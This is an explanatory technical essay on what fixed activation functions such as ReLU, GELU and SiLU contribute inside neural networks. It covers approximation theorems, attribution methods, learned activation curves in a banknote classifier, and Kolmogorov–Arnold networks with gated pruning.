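# What fixed activation functions do inside deep networks, and how their role can be made visible

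## What an activation function does, and why its role in a trained network is hard to state

An artificial neural network is a function built from many copies of a small unit called a neuron. A neuron takes numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$, multiplies each $x_i$ by its own weight $w_i$, and adds the products and another number, the bias $b$. The sum, $t = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$, is the neuron's pre-activation. The neuron then applies a fixed function of one variable, the activation function, to $t$. The result is the activation. Although the activation depends on the input, the activation function is the same for every input and usually for every neuron in a layer.

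Training adjusts the weights and biases, billions of them in a large model, until the outputs fit the data. It does not change the activation function, which designers choose beforehand from a short list. In the table, $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$, and $s$ is the sigmoid.

| Function | Formula | At −2 | At 0 | At 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $\max(t, 0)$ | 0 | 0 | 2 |
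| GELU | $t\,\Phi(t)$ | −0.05 | 0 | 1.95 |
| SiLU | $t\,s(t)$ | −0.24 | 0 | 1.76 |
| Sigmoid | $s(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| Tanh | $(e^{t}-e^{-t})/(e^{t}+e^{-t})$ | −0.96 | 0 | 0.96 |

ReLU (rectified linear unit) passes positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. GELU and SiLU are similar but smooth. Each multiplies the pre-activation by a value between 0 and 1, so both dip slightly below zero for negative inputs. Sigmoid and tanh flatten out for large positive and large negative inputs.

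Transformers, the networks behind current language models, keep most of these neurons in blocks known as MLP layers (for multi-layer perceptron). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the standard form:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

Here $h$ is the vector that represents one position in the text. The matrix $W_1$ maps it to a much longer vector of pre-activations, $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately, and $W_2$ maps the activations back to the original length. Many newer models, Llama 3 among them, use a gated layer instead, $W_2\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_1h) \odot Vh\big)$, where $V$ is a further matrix and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. (Without the SiLU this becomes a bilinear layer, which is easier to analyse.)

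We know little about what an activation function contributes to the computation of a particular trained network, even though we know the function's formula.

### Without a nonlinearity, layers collapse

Suppose the activation function is the identity, so that each neuron simply outputs its pre-activation. The first of two layers then outputs $h = W_1x + b_1$, and the second outputs $W_2h + b_2$. Put the first expression into the second, and the two layers together compute

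$$Mx + c, \quad \text{with } M = W_2W_1 \text{ and } c = W_2b_1 + b_2,$$

which is one matrix applied to $x$ plus one constant vector: an affine map. A third layer goes the same way, and so does a hundredth. As Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out, such a network cannot represent a curved decision boundary, whatever its depth.

Without an activation function between them, linear layers collapse into a single matrix, which makes the network easier to read. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of that matrix is the amount by which output $i$ changes when input $j$ rises by one, and it is the same whatever the input values are. A ReLU between the layers prevents this collapse because it does not preserve addition: ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) is 3, but ReLU(3 − 2) is 1. The two matrices in $W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x + b_1)$ therefore can't simply be multiplied together. For a given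 input, each ReLU neuron is either on or off, and with that pattern fixed the matrices do multiply out, but another input may give a different matrix. GELU and SiLU neurons have no clear on and off states, so their layers don't reduce to a matrix in this way even for a single input.

### What the approximation theorems prove

Theory does settle which activation functions can work in principle. Funahashi and others independently proved the first universal approximation theorem in 1989, as *A closer look at the approximation capabilities of neural networks* (2020) recounts, and in 1991 Hornik extended it to every continuous activation function that is bounded and not constant. Leshno and colleagues later found the exact condition. In the version in *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026), the networks have one hidden layer, a continuous activation function $\sigma$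 and any number $m$ of neurons:

$$L(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \alpha_j\,\sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j)$$

Networks of this kind can approximate every continuous function on any closed and bounded region to any desired accuracy if and only if $\sigma$ is not a polynomial.

Polynomials fail because adding neurons never raises the degree of the sum. If $\sigma$ has degree 3, every term is a polynomial of degree at most 3 in the inputs, and so is the sum. ReLU passes the test because it is zero on all negative numbers but not everywhere, which is impossible for a polynomial. *A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations* (2026) uses the same argument for a GELU-like function that is zero on the left, quadratic in the middle and linear on the right.

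Zhao works through a construction in which each neuron's job is clear. The network approximates a function $g$ on the interval from 0 to 1, whose slope never exceeds $\rho$, to within an error of $\varepsilon$. It has one neuron for each of the grid points $x_1, x_2, \dots$, which are spaced $\varepsilon/\rho$ apart. The activation function of the neuron at $x_i$ is a step, 0 below $x_i$ and 1 from $x_i$ on, and its outgoing weight is $g(x_i) - g(x_{i-1})$. As $x$ increases, the neurons switch on in turn, and each adds the change in $g$ since the previous grid point. For a maximum slope of 10 and an error of 0.01, this takes about a thousand neurons. With ten inputs instead of one, a grid with the same spacing has about $10^{30}$ cells.

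The universal approximation theorem guarantees that a suitable network exists, but not that a trained network will resemble it. The theorem gives no method for finding the weights and no usable limit on the network's size. *A closer look at the approximation capabilities of neural networks* notes that the number of hidden neurons could be arbitrarily large. The theorem also applies equally to ReLU, GELU and tanh, so it cannot explain what any of them does in a trained network.

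One of the later proofs contains a hint of the trouble. *Universal Approximation with Deep Narrow Networks* (2019) needs neurons that pass a number along unchanged, in a network where every neuron must apply the same nonlinear $\sigma$. The way out is to use only a tiny stretch of the curve. If $\sigma$ has a nonzero slope $\sigma'(a)$ at some point $a$, then by the definition of a derivative

$$\frac{\sigma(a + hx) - \sigma(a)}{h\,\sigma'(a)} \to x \quad \text{as } h \to 0.$$

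With GELU, $a = 0$ and $h = 0.001$, an input of 3 comes out as 3.007. With ReLU and $a = 1$, the copy is exact as long as $1 + hx$ stays positive. A neuron with a nonlinear activation function can therefore compute a purely linear function.

### The same two neurons, linear or not

Whether ReLU neurons make a network nonlinear can depend on the weights that follow them. Take a single input $x$ and two hidden neurons, ReLU($x$) and ReLU($-x$). At $x = 3$ their activations are 3 and 0, and at $x = -3$ they are 0 and 3. If the output neuron adds them, the network computes the absolute value $\lvert x \rvert$, which no linear layer could compute. If it subtracts the second from the first, the network computes $x$, which needs no hidden layer. The hidden activations are the same in both cases for every input.

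Between these extremes lies everything else. For outgoing weights $a$ and $c$,

$$a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = \frac{a-c}{2}\,x + \frac{a+c}{2}\,\lvert x \rvert.$$

With $a = 1$ and $c = -0.9$, the result is $0.95x + 0.05\lvert x \rvert$, a straight line with a barely visible kink. A hidden layer normally feeds many neurons. One may add the pair's two outputs while another subtracts one from the other, so the same pair gives the first neuron a nonlinear function of $x$ and the second a linear one.

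The example also works with GELU, which lacks ReLU's sharp corner. Since $\Phi(x) + \Phi(-x) = 1$, GELU($x$) − GELU($-x$) is exactly $x$, and GELU($x$) + GELU($-x$) is a rounded version of $\lvert x \rvert$. SiLU behaves the same way. With tanh, however, the sum is zero and the difference is $2\tanh(x)$, which is still curved.

Studying a neuron and its incoming weights is therefore not enough to determine what its nonlinearity is for. The outgoing weights matter just as much, and in a deep network they lead to further neurons, about which the same question arises. The role also depends on the data. If $x$ is never negative in practice, ReLU($x$) is linear over all the values that occur.

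### Different hidden neurons, same function

Knowing the network's input-output function completely does not determine what its hidden neurons do. For inputs above −10, the absolute value also equals $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x + 10) + 10$. This network has two hidden neurons as well, but one of them is active throughout that range and only passes on a shifted copy of $x$. Describing $\lvert x \rvert$ as "positive part plus negative part" fits how the earlier network computes it, but not how this one does.

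In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) list several changes to a ReLU network that leave its output unchanged. One can reorder the neurons in a layer, or multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. One can also duplicate a neuron and halve the outgoing weights of both copies, or insert a neuron with arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, which may respond strongly to some feature of the input but contributes nothing to the output.

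To test how far this freedom extends, they trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They then used an optimisation procedure to reshape its hidden activations on 1,024 training images until a plot of them resembled a picture of two elephants. The predicted digit stayed the same for every training image, but the full output did not, so the reshaped network was not exactly equivalent to the original. However, changes that preserve the output exactly were enough on their own to scramble the pattern of similarities between the hidden representations of different images.

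Braun and colleagues built the elephants by hand, not through ordinary training, so these examples don't show that hidden neurons in trained networks are arbitrary. When the team added random noise to the weights, networks with rescaled, duplicated or idle neurons lost accuracy faster than the networks as trained. A training process that favours robust weights would therefore tend to avoid such neurons. Braun and colleagues regard this tendency as a bias of training and warn against relying on it without separate justification.

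The activation function also limits how hidden neurons can be mixed without changing the network's output. In a two-layer linear network, one can insert any invertible matrix $Q$ after the first layer and its inverse before the second, which mixes the hidden neurons but leaves the output the same. ReLU blocks nearly all such mixing because it acts on each neuron separately. For this reason, Barez and colleagues call the neuron axes of an MLP layer a privileged basis, one whose coordinates are meaningful, unlike those of a space that can be rotated without consequence.

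The linear case also shows why it is a separate difficulty that layers with a ReLU between them can't be multiplied together. Hidden neurons in a linear network are even less unique than in a ReLU network, and what each one does depends on the next layer's weights. The network as a whole can still be understood, because $Q$ and its inverse cancel in the product $W_2W_1$, which describes the network without reference to its hidden layer. A ReLU between the layers prevents them from being reduced to a single product in this way.

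### Attribution gives a score

A common response is to measure importance without explaining the computation. Attribution methods score each input or neuron by its contribution to one particular output. The oldest kind for image classifiers is the saliency map, which computes the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel and displays its size as brightness. Small changes to the brightest pixels would alter the output most.

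A saliency map fails on the two-neuron example. At $x = 3$, $\lvert x \rvert$ and $x$ both have slope 1, so the map is the same for a network that takes the absolute value and one that returns its input unchanged. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) notes more generally that an explanation from gradients is only as valid as the local linear approximation behind it. This limitation matters here because the question about an activation function is how it makes the network differ from a linear one.

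Conductance is a more careful score, and it applies to hidden neurons. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, start from a neutral baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, and move in a straight line to the actual input $x$. At each point along the way they multiply the sensitivity of the output $F$ to the neuron $y$ by the sensitivity of the neuron to each input, weight the product by how far that input moves in all, and add up the results. Let $z_\alpha$ be the point that lies a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line, and let $u_i$ be the total change in input $i$. The conductance of $y$ is then

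$$\int_0^1 \left.\frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\right|_{z_\alpha} \Big(\sum_i u_i \left.\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\right|_{z_\alpha}\Big)\, d\alpha.$$

The path matters because the output can saturate. Suppose $y = 2x$, the output is the smaller of $y$ and 1, and the input is $x = 1$ with baseline 0. (The paper prints a maximum here, but its numbers only work with a minimum.) At the input, the output no longer changes with $y$, so the gradient is zero and $y$ looks irrelevant. Conductance also counts the first half of the path, where the output was still rising, so it gives $y$ a score of 1. The scores in any one hidden layer add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness.

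In experiments, the method finds neurons that affect the network's predictions. Dhamdhere and colleagues applied it to an image classifier with 5,484 filters, which are groups of neurons that use the same weights at different places in the image. On a sample of 100 images, they had to switch off an average of 3.7 of the highest-scoring filters to change the predicted label. The scores had a correlation of 0.79 with the effect of removing each filter, compared with 0.07 for the raw activations. A cruder score, gradient times activation, reached 0.92, but Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that the test favours it because removing one filter at a time is close to computing a gradient.

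Yet conductance, applied to the two ReLU neurons with a baseline of 0, only credits each network's output to whichever neuron was on. At $x = 3$ the scores are 3 and 0 in both networks. At $x = -3$ they are 0 and 3 in the network whose output neuron adds, and 0 and −3 in the one whose output neuron subtracts. Someone comparing the scores across many inputs could work out that one network computes an absolute value, but the scores do not contain that description. Likewise, Dhamdhere and colleagues looked at the pictures on which one filter scored highly and concluded that it highlights glare.

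Attribution methods also have reliability problems. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which some gradient-based attributions turned out to be independent of the model they were supposed to explain, and other work in which an adversary could train a model to produce any attribution map. Barez and colleagues still recommend attribution for triage and debugging, which seems fair, since a list of the filters that decided a prediction is a good place to start looking.

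### What the surveys report about MLP layers

Surveys of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover the computations inside trained networks, describe MLP layers in general terms. According to Barez and colleagues, attention heads (the other main component of a transformer) mostly move information between positions in the text, while MLP layers often transform features and retrieve facts. This describes the layer as a whole, without separating what the activation function does from what the two matrices around it do.

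Interpreting the layer one neuron at a time has mostly been disappointing, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several apparently unrelated things. A widely used remedy is the transcoder, a second network that learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input through a wide hidden layer in which only a few units are active at a time. These units are often easier to name than the original neurons. But a transcoder has its own activation function, so it replaces one nonlinearity with another, and it reproduces the layer's output imperfectly. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers replaced all the MLP layers of an 18-layer transformer with a cross-layer transcoder, the model's top prediction stayed the same on only about half of the prompts.

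Sharkey and colleagues argue more broadly that networks implement their mechanisms through weights and nonlinearities, but the dominant methods take apart the activations that enter and leave those mechanisms. How the weights compute the outgoing activations from the incoming ones has received little attention.

### Two measures of a replacement

Anyone who swaps a layer for something simpler has to say how good the substitute is. Variance explained compares the two outputs directly. If the layer outputs $y$ and the approximation $\hat{y}$, with $\bar{y}$ the average output over the data, it is

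$$1 - \frac{\sum \lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert y - \bar{y} \rVert^2}.$$

A value of 1 means the approximation is a perfect copy, and a value of 0 means it does no better than always outputting the average.

If $x$ in the two-neuron example follows a standard normal distribution, the best-fitting straight line explains all the variance of ReLU($x$) − ReLU($-x$), none of the variance of ReLU($x$) + ReLU($-x$), and about 73 per cent of the variance of ReLU($x$) alone. A straight line can therefore explain most of a neuron's variance even when the neuron outputs zero for half of its inputs, and later layers may depend on the 27 per cent that the line misses.

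Perplexity measures the damage further downstream, in the predictions of a language model. If the model assigns probability $p_k$ to the word or word fragment that actually comes at position $k$ of a text with $N$ positions, its perplexity is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \log p_k\Big).$$

A model that always split its probability evenly among 20 candidates, including the right one, would have a perplexity of 20; lower is better. The test compares the model's perplexity on the same text before and after the nonlinearity is replaced. Because perplexity averages over the whole text, it can stay nearly unchanged even when the replacement spoils a few predictions that needed the nonlinearity.

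## A small classifier whose activation curves are learned and read

One way to avoid these difficulties is to replace fixed activation functions with learned ones. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2020) write in *Scalable Partial Explainability in Neural Networks via Flexible Activation Functions* that the exact role of neurons with fixed activation functions is uncertain, and that saliency maps and similar methods relate inputs to outputs without examining the operations in between. They built a small network without weights, in which every neuron learns its own activation function. After training, they plotted these functions and used the plots to explain the network's output.

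Learned activation functions were not new. Piazza, Uncini and Zenobi used polynomials with adjustable coefficients in 1992, and in 1998 Vecci, Piazza and Uncini used splines, which are smooth curves pieced together from polynomials. Agostinelli, Hoffman and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Activation Functions to Improve Deep Neural Networks*, gave each neuron a function made of straight segments:

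$$h(t) = \max(0, t) + \sum_{s=1}^{S} a_s \max(0, -t + b_s)$$

The designer chooses the number of bends, $S$, and gradient descent learns where each bend lies ($b_s$) and how sharp it is ($a_s$). Every term in this formula is a ReLU, so a neuron with two learned bends is equivalent to three ordinary ReLU neurons that receive the same weighted sum, two of them with its sign reversed. According to *A survey on modern trainable activation functions* (2020), many trainable activation functions are likewise equivalent to extra layers of neurons with fixed functions and constrained weights. Learning the function may make a computation easier to see, but it often doesn't let the network compute anything that it couldn't compute with fixed functions.

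Sun and colleagues wanted curves that people could interpret. They rejected the three earlier types because, in their view, straight segments overfit easily, polynomials are hard to adjust in one place without changing the rest, and splines are hard to express as a formula. They chose Gaussian processes instead, which Urban, Basalla and van der Smagt had already used for activation functions in 2017.

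### The Kolmogorov–Arnold superposition theorem

The layout of the network comes from a theorem about functions of several variables. At the turn of the twentieth century, David Hilbert conjectured that some continuous functions of three variables cannot be built from functions of two. As Mukherjee and Talukdar recount in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026), Arnold disproved this in 1957, and in the same year Kolmogorov proved that addition and continuous functions of one variable are enough. For every continuous function $f$ of $d \ge 2$ inputs between 0 and 1,

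$$f(x_1, \dots, x_d) = \sum_{q=1}^{2d+1} \Phi_q\Big(\sum_{p=1}^{d} \varphi_{q,p}(x_p)\Big).$$

Each inner function $\varphi_{q,p}$ takes one input, and each outer function $\Phi_q$ takes a sum of $d$ inner results. With five inputs, there are 55 inner and 11 outer functions.

Multiplication can be represented by different sets of curves. Since $x_1x_2 = \tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2$, two outer functions, $u^2/4$ and $-u^2/4$, are enough. For positive inputs one is enough, because $x_1x_2 = \exp(\ln x_1 + \ln x_2)$. Someone reading the curves would find a difference of squares in the first version and a sum of logarithms in the second. Mukherjee and Talukdar call the representation highly non-unique.

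The inner functions may also reveal nothing about $f$. In the theorem they are the same for every $f$, and only the outer functions change. Schmidt-Hieber (2020), in *The Kolmogorov-Arnold representation theorem revisited*, gives a simplified construction that makes the reason clear. Take the inputs 0.12 and 0.34. One inner function spaces out the digits of the first input to give 0.1020, and the other turns the second input into 0.0304. Their sum, 0.1324, contains the digits of both inputs, so a single outer function can recover them and return the right value of $f$. The inner functions merely encode the inputs. (Those in this construction have jumps. Kolmogorov's are continuous, which is much harder to achieve and takes more terms.)

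Researchers have long disputed whether the theorem matters for neural networks. Girosi and Poggio (1989), in *Representation Properties of Networks*, called it irrelevant. Kurkova (1991), in *Kolmogorov’s Theorem Is Relevant*, summarises their objections that the inner functions are extremely rough and that the outer functions depend on $f$ in a way no fixed set of parameters can capture. She answered that a network only has to approximate $f$, and that sums of ordinary sigmoid neurons can replace both kinds of function for that purpose.

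Kurkova also explains where the number $2d+1$ comes from. The inner functions resemble staircases and divide the input space into small boxes with gaps between them. The approximation works inside the boxes but can fail in the gaps, so the construction uses $2d+1$ shifted copies of the grid, arranged so that any one input value falls into a gap in at most one copy. With five inputs, at most five of the eleven copies can fail at any point, and the other six outweigh them.

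### How the network computes and learns

Sun and colleagues call an outer function and the inner functions that feed it a unit. Their network for five inputs has two units, and therefore ten inner and two outer curves. Each input goes unchanged into its own curve in each unit. The unit adds the five results and passes the sum through its outer curve, and the network's output is the sum of the two units. (The later Kolmogorov–Arnold networks stack more layers of learned curves.)

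Each curve starts from six control points in random positions. A Gaussian process then draws a smooth curve through or near them. Formally it is a probability distribution over curves, and its kernel $k(x, x')$ sets how closely the heights of a curve at $x$ and $x'$ are related. The network uses the rational quadratic kernel:

$$k(x, x') = \sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{(x-x')^2}{2\alpha l^2}\right)^{-\alpha}$$

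For example, with $\sigma = 1$, $\alpha = 1$ and $l = 0.5$, the kernel is 1 at distance 0, 0.67 at distance 0.5 and 0.11 at distance 2. A control point therefore influences nearby parts of the curve much more than distant ones.

The activation function is the average of all the curves that the distribution allows, given the control points. If these lie at positions $x_1, \dots, x_6$ and have heights $y = (y_1, \dots, y_6)$, the average is

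$$\varphi(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{6} c_i\,k(x, x_i), \quad \text{with } c = (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}y.$$

Here $K$ is the 6 × 6 table of kernel values between the control points, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\sigma_n^2$ is an allowance for noise, which means the curve does not have to pass through every point. With a single control point at height 1, a kernel value of 1 and a noise allowance of 0.1, the curve would reach only 0.91 at that point. Sun and colleagues rely on this to prevent overfitting, since a control point that is out of line with its neighbours can be treated as noise.

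At each step, gradient descent works out how the error would change if a control point moved slightly sideways or up, and shifts the point in the direction that reduces the error. The network has 12 curves with six points each and two coordinates per point, or 144 adjustable coordinates. A separate procedure sets $\sigma$, $\alpha$ and $l$ to the values that make the control points most probable. Sun and colleagues estimated the slopes from small differences to save computation, and report no clear gain in accuracy from exact slopes.

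### The banknote experiment

Sun and colleagues tested the network on a public dataset of 1,372 images of genuine and forged banknotes. Each image is reduced to four numbers: the variance, skewness and kurtosis of its wavelet transform, which separates coarse from fine detail, and the entropy of the image itself. The researchers rescaled each number to lie between −1 and 1 and added a fifth input of random noise to see whether the network would ignore it.

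Sun and colleagues trained the network on 70 per cent of the notes and held back 30 per cent. The target was 1 for a genuine note and 0 for a forged one, and the network's output was rounded to the nearer of the two. After about 120 passes through the training data, accuracy reached 100 per cent on both sets. They give 99.2 per cent for a support vector machine, a standard classifier that looks for the widest margin between two classes. On a held-out set of about 412 notes, the difference is roughly three notes, and they do not report how much either figure varies between random splits.

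### Reading the curves

The outer curve of unit 1 has an output range of about 0.8, compared with about 0.25 for unit 2. Sun and colleagues conclude that unit 1 has the greater influence on the decision. The arithmetic supports this conclusion, because unit 2 can change the decision only for notes whose unit 1 output falls within a particular band 0.25 wide. The ranges do not show how many notes fall within that band.

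Variance, skewness and kurtosis have the largest effect on unit 1, whose outer curve tends towards two levels, one for each class. Kurtosis dominates unit 2, where its curve changes rapidly between 0 and 0.5. The entropy curves have a narrow range in both units. The curves for the noise input contribute almost nothing, which is a useful check because noise should have no effect. A stronger check would have been to flatten the noise curves, or remove unit 2, and measure the accuracy again, but Sun and colleagues don't report doing this.

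The direction of an effect is harder to read. The skewness curve in unit 1 falls slightly and then rises, and Sun and colleagues infer from this curve and the outer curve that lower skewness makes a note more likely to count as genuine. The outer curve matters because one could turn all of a unit's inner curves upside down, mirror the outer curve to match, and leave the output unchanged. Skewness also has little effect on any note whose other inputs already put the sum on a flat part of the outer curve. An inner curve therefore shows what an input adds to the unit's internal sum, which is not the same as its effect on the decision.

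Sources also disagree about which label marks genuine notes. Sun and colleagues code them as 1, as does the documentation in treemisc's *banknote2* (2022), but *Hyperparameter-Free Neurochaos Learning Algorithm for Classification* (2025) lists them as class 0. The rules that *A Nested Genetic Algorithm for Explaining Classification Data Sets with Decision Rules* (2022) derives from the same data assign notes with high skewness to class 0 unless their variance is very low. This fits Sun and colleagues' reading if class 0 means forged. If class 0 means genuine, they have read the curve correctly but drawn the wrong conclusion about banknotes.

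### What the experiment supports

The perfect score is weak evidence for the design, because simple methods also do well on this dataset. *MAGIX* (2017) reports close to 99 per cent for a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. In *Logic interpretations of ANN partition cells* (2024), an ordinary neural network reaches 100 per cent on a version with 1,220 notes, and variance and skewness alone give 87 per cent. The genetic algorithm's ten rules make 33 errors and cover 99.6 per cent of the data. They are less accurate than the learned curves, but a person can apply them by hand.

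The theorem does not explain the score either. For five inputs it allows up to eleven outer functions, and the network has only two. The curves also differ in smoothness. Ismailov (2024) notes in *Addressing common misinterpretations of KART and UAT in neural network literature* that the most smoothness the theorem's inner functions can have is a limit on their steepness, whereas every curve from a rational quadratic kernel is perfectly smooth. Two units with smooth curves were evidently enough for these banknotes, and they can represent some functions, such as the product above, but nothing guarantees that they can represent whichever function a task requires.

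Sun and colleagues describe the trained model as symbolic, which is true in the sense that it can be written down exactly. The formula has 12 curves with six kernel terms each, and the sums for ten of the curves are nested inside the other two. Readers would learn little from these 72 terms without plotting them. A spline through six points is also an exact formula, with at most five polynomial pieces, so having a single expression instead of several seems like a small advantage.

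The larger limitation is that the experiment cannot show what a fixed activation function such as ReLU or GELU does inside a network, which is the question Sun and colleagues started from. They did not examine any network with fixed activation functions. They also changed the wiring along with the functions, and much of the readability may come from the wiring. Each inner curve has a single named input, while a neuron in an ordinary first layer receives a mixture of all five inputs. Fixed ReLUs wired in the same way might be nearly as easy to read, since five of them and a bias can reproduce any curve made of five straight segments. Sun and colleagues did not make this comparison, so their results do not separate the effect of learning the functions from the effect of the wiring.

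They acknowledge a trade-off between expressive power and ease of explanation. In their tests, more units and more control points per curve lowered the error. But they argue that people overlook small variations in a detailed curve and confuse the roles of several units, so explanation gets harder faster than accuracy improves. They measured the error but not the difficulty of explanation, which would take a study with human readers. The number of curves gives some idea of that difficulty. With five inputs, two units have 12 curves, and the theorem's full eleven units would have 66.

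Sun and colleagues suggest that their model could serve as the final interpretation layer of a deep network, but they did not test this. Sun, Li and colleagues (2021) again report only the banknote case in a two-page AAAI student abstract of the work, published under the same title. In a deep network, the inputs to the final layer would be the activations of earlier neurons, which have no names such as "skewness". With 1,000 inputs, two units would need 2,002 curves. Each curve would show how the output depends on one of these activations, but the fixed activation functions in the earlier layers would be as hard to interpret as before.

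## Kolmogorov–Arnold networks: a learned curve on every connection

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) extend the layout of the banknote classifier to any number of layers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KAN*, proposed them as an alternative to ordinary networks with fixed activation functions. The neurons in a KAN only add. Each connection between two neurons carries its own learned function of one variable, which replaces both the weight and the activation function. If $x_i^{(\ell)}$ is the output of neuron $i$ in layer $\ell$, which has $n_\ell$ neurons, then neuron $j$ in the next layer computes

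$$x_j^{(\ell+1)} = \sum_{i=1}^{n_\ell} \varphi_{\ell ij}\big(x_i^{(\ell)}\big).$$

A list of layer sizes describes a KAN's structure. A KAN of shape [2, 2, 1, 1] has two inputs, a layer of two neurons, a layer of one neuron and one output. It has 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 connections, and therefore seven curves.

An ordinary ReLU network fits the same formula, apart from its biases, if every curve has the form $w_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. All the curves that leave one neuron then have the same shape and differ only in scale. KANs drop this restriction, which makes the earlier example of $\lvert x \rvert$ and $x$ easier to read. If one neuron in the next layer uses $\lvert x \rvert$ and another uses $x$, the connection to the first can have a V-shaped curve and the connection to the second a straight line. A plot of each curve shows whether that connection is nonlinear.

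### How a spline makes a curve

Liu and colleagues build each curve from a SiLU and a spline:

$$\varphi(x) = w_b\,\mathrm{SiLU}(x) + w_s \sum_{m=1}^{G+k} c_m B_m(x)$$

The functions $B_m$ are smooth bumps made of polynomial pieces of degree $k$, usually 3, on a grid of $G$ intervals. Training adjusts the coefficients $c_m$ and the two scales, $w_b$ and $w_s$, but not the shapes of the bumps. With degree 3, each bump spans four intervals, so changing one coefficient changes the curve only within those intervals. At a grid point where three neighbouring bumps with coefficients $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ overlap, the height of the spline is $(c_1 + 4c_2 + c_3)/6$. With ten intervals, each connection has 13 coefficients and two scales, or 15 numbers, compared with a single weight in an ordinary network.

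At the start of training, the spline part is close to zero, so each connection computes roughly $w_b\,\mathrm{SiLU}(x)$ and the KAN is almost an ordinary SiLU network without biases. Training then bends the individual curves away from SiLU. The values that reach a curve can drift off its grid, so the training procedure periodically moves the grid to cover them.

Liu and colleagues prove that if some arrangement of sufficiently smooth curves represents the target function exactly, cubic splines can approximate it with an error that shrinks in proportion to $G^{-4}$. Doubling the number of intervals, $G$, therefore cuts the error by a factor of about 16. This rate does not depend on the number of inputs, although the constant multiplying $G^{-4}$ may.

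### From a trained network to a formula

Much of the interest in KANs comes from the hope of turning a trained network into a formula. Bagrow and Bongard (2026), in *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, use a small example to show where this can go wrong. They trained KANs of shape [2, 2, 1, 1] on 1,024 points from

$$z = \sin(x + y^2), \quad \text{with } x \text{ and } y \text{ between } -2 \text{ and } 2.$$

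The network has more curves than necessary. In one exact solution, the first layer sends $x$ and $y^2$ to the same neuron, one later curve is a sine, another is a straight line, and the remaining three are zero. The network can closely approximate this solution because cubic splines can represent $x$ and $y^2$ exactly and, with ten intervals, can approximate a sine from −2 to 6, the range of $x + y^2$, to within about 0.005.

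The usual route to a formula begins during training, with a penalty on the size of the curves. Under gradient descent such a penalty shrinks the unimportant curves but rarely makes them exactly zero, so a pruning step after training removes the weakest. In the example this should leave four curves. A fitting procedure then compares each of them with a library of familiar functions, such as $x$, $x^2$, $\sin x$ and $e^x$. For every library function $g$ it looks for the four constants that bring

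$$a\,g(bx + c) + d$$

closest to the learned curve. If the curve for $y$ came out as $0.5y^2 - 1$, the square would match it perfectly, with $a = 0.5$, $b = 1$, $c = 0$ and $d = -1$. The best match replaces the spline, and a last round of training adjusts the constants of all the curves together.

Seow (2026), in *CAT Bond Pricing with Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, used a similar method for catastrophe bonds, which lose their value for investors if disaster losses pass a threshold. Simulating a price is slow, so a formula would be useful. The network had five inputs, including the interest rate and the frequency of disasters. After pruning, Seow refined the spline grids to sharpen the curves before matching them to the library. The resulting formula had an average error of 0.483 per cent on 90,000 simulated prices not used to fit it. But the network only had to learn a correction to an approximate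 formula that Seow supplied.

The standard KAN fitted $\sin(x + y^2)$ fairly well, but none of its seven curves resembled $x$, $y^2$ or a sine, so matching the curves to known functions would have been unlikely to recover the formula.

Bagrow and Bongard object to the matching step on more general grounds, in a companion paper discussed below. Splines can take shapes that no library function fits. The procedure also converts each curve separately, ignoring the effect on the rest of the network, and a small mismatch in an early curve grows if a steep curve follows it. Matching also happens after training, so nothing during training pushes the curves toward shapes that library functions can fit.

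### Closing connections and choosing a depth

Their remedy is to let training decide which curves to keep. Each curve gets a gate, a number that multiplies its output. A gate should end up at 0 or 1, but gradient descent cannot work with a quantity that jumps between two values. Bagrow and Bongard therefore use a random gate with an adjustable parameter $\alpha$, a method they take from work by Louizos, Welling and Kingma in 2018. At each training step, the computer draws $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and calculates

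$$s = \mathrm{sigmoid}\Big(\frac{\ln u - \ln(1-u) + \alpha}{\tau}\Big), \qquad \tilde z = \min\big(1, \max(0,\; 1.2\,s - 0.1)\big).$$

The second formula stretches $s$ slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1 and cuts off the excess, so the gate is often exactly 0 or exactly 1. With the paper's settings, $\tau = 2/3$ and a starting value of $\alpha = -1$, a gate is initially open (above 0) about 64 per cent of the time. The training objective penalises the expected number of open gates, weighted by a constant $\beta$. After training, a curve stays if its gate is open more than half the time.

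On $\sin(x + y^2)$ the gates improved the fit, and the curves in the first layer now resembled $x$ and $y^2$, but the sine was spread over the two later layers. A gate cannot correct this, because the last hidden neuron has only one connection to the output, and closing it would disconnect the output. The signal therefore has to pass through two curves in sequence, and infinitely many pairs of curves combine to give a sine. If the first is $e^{u/4}$ and the second is $\sin(4 \ln v)$, together they compute $\sin u$, although neither is a sine.

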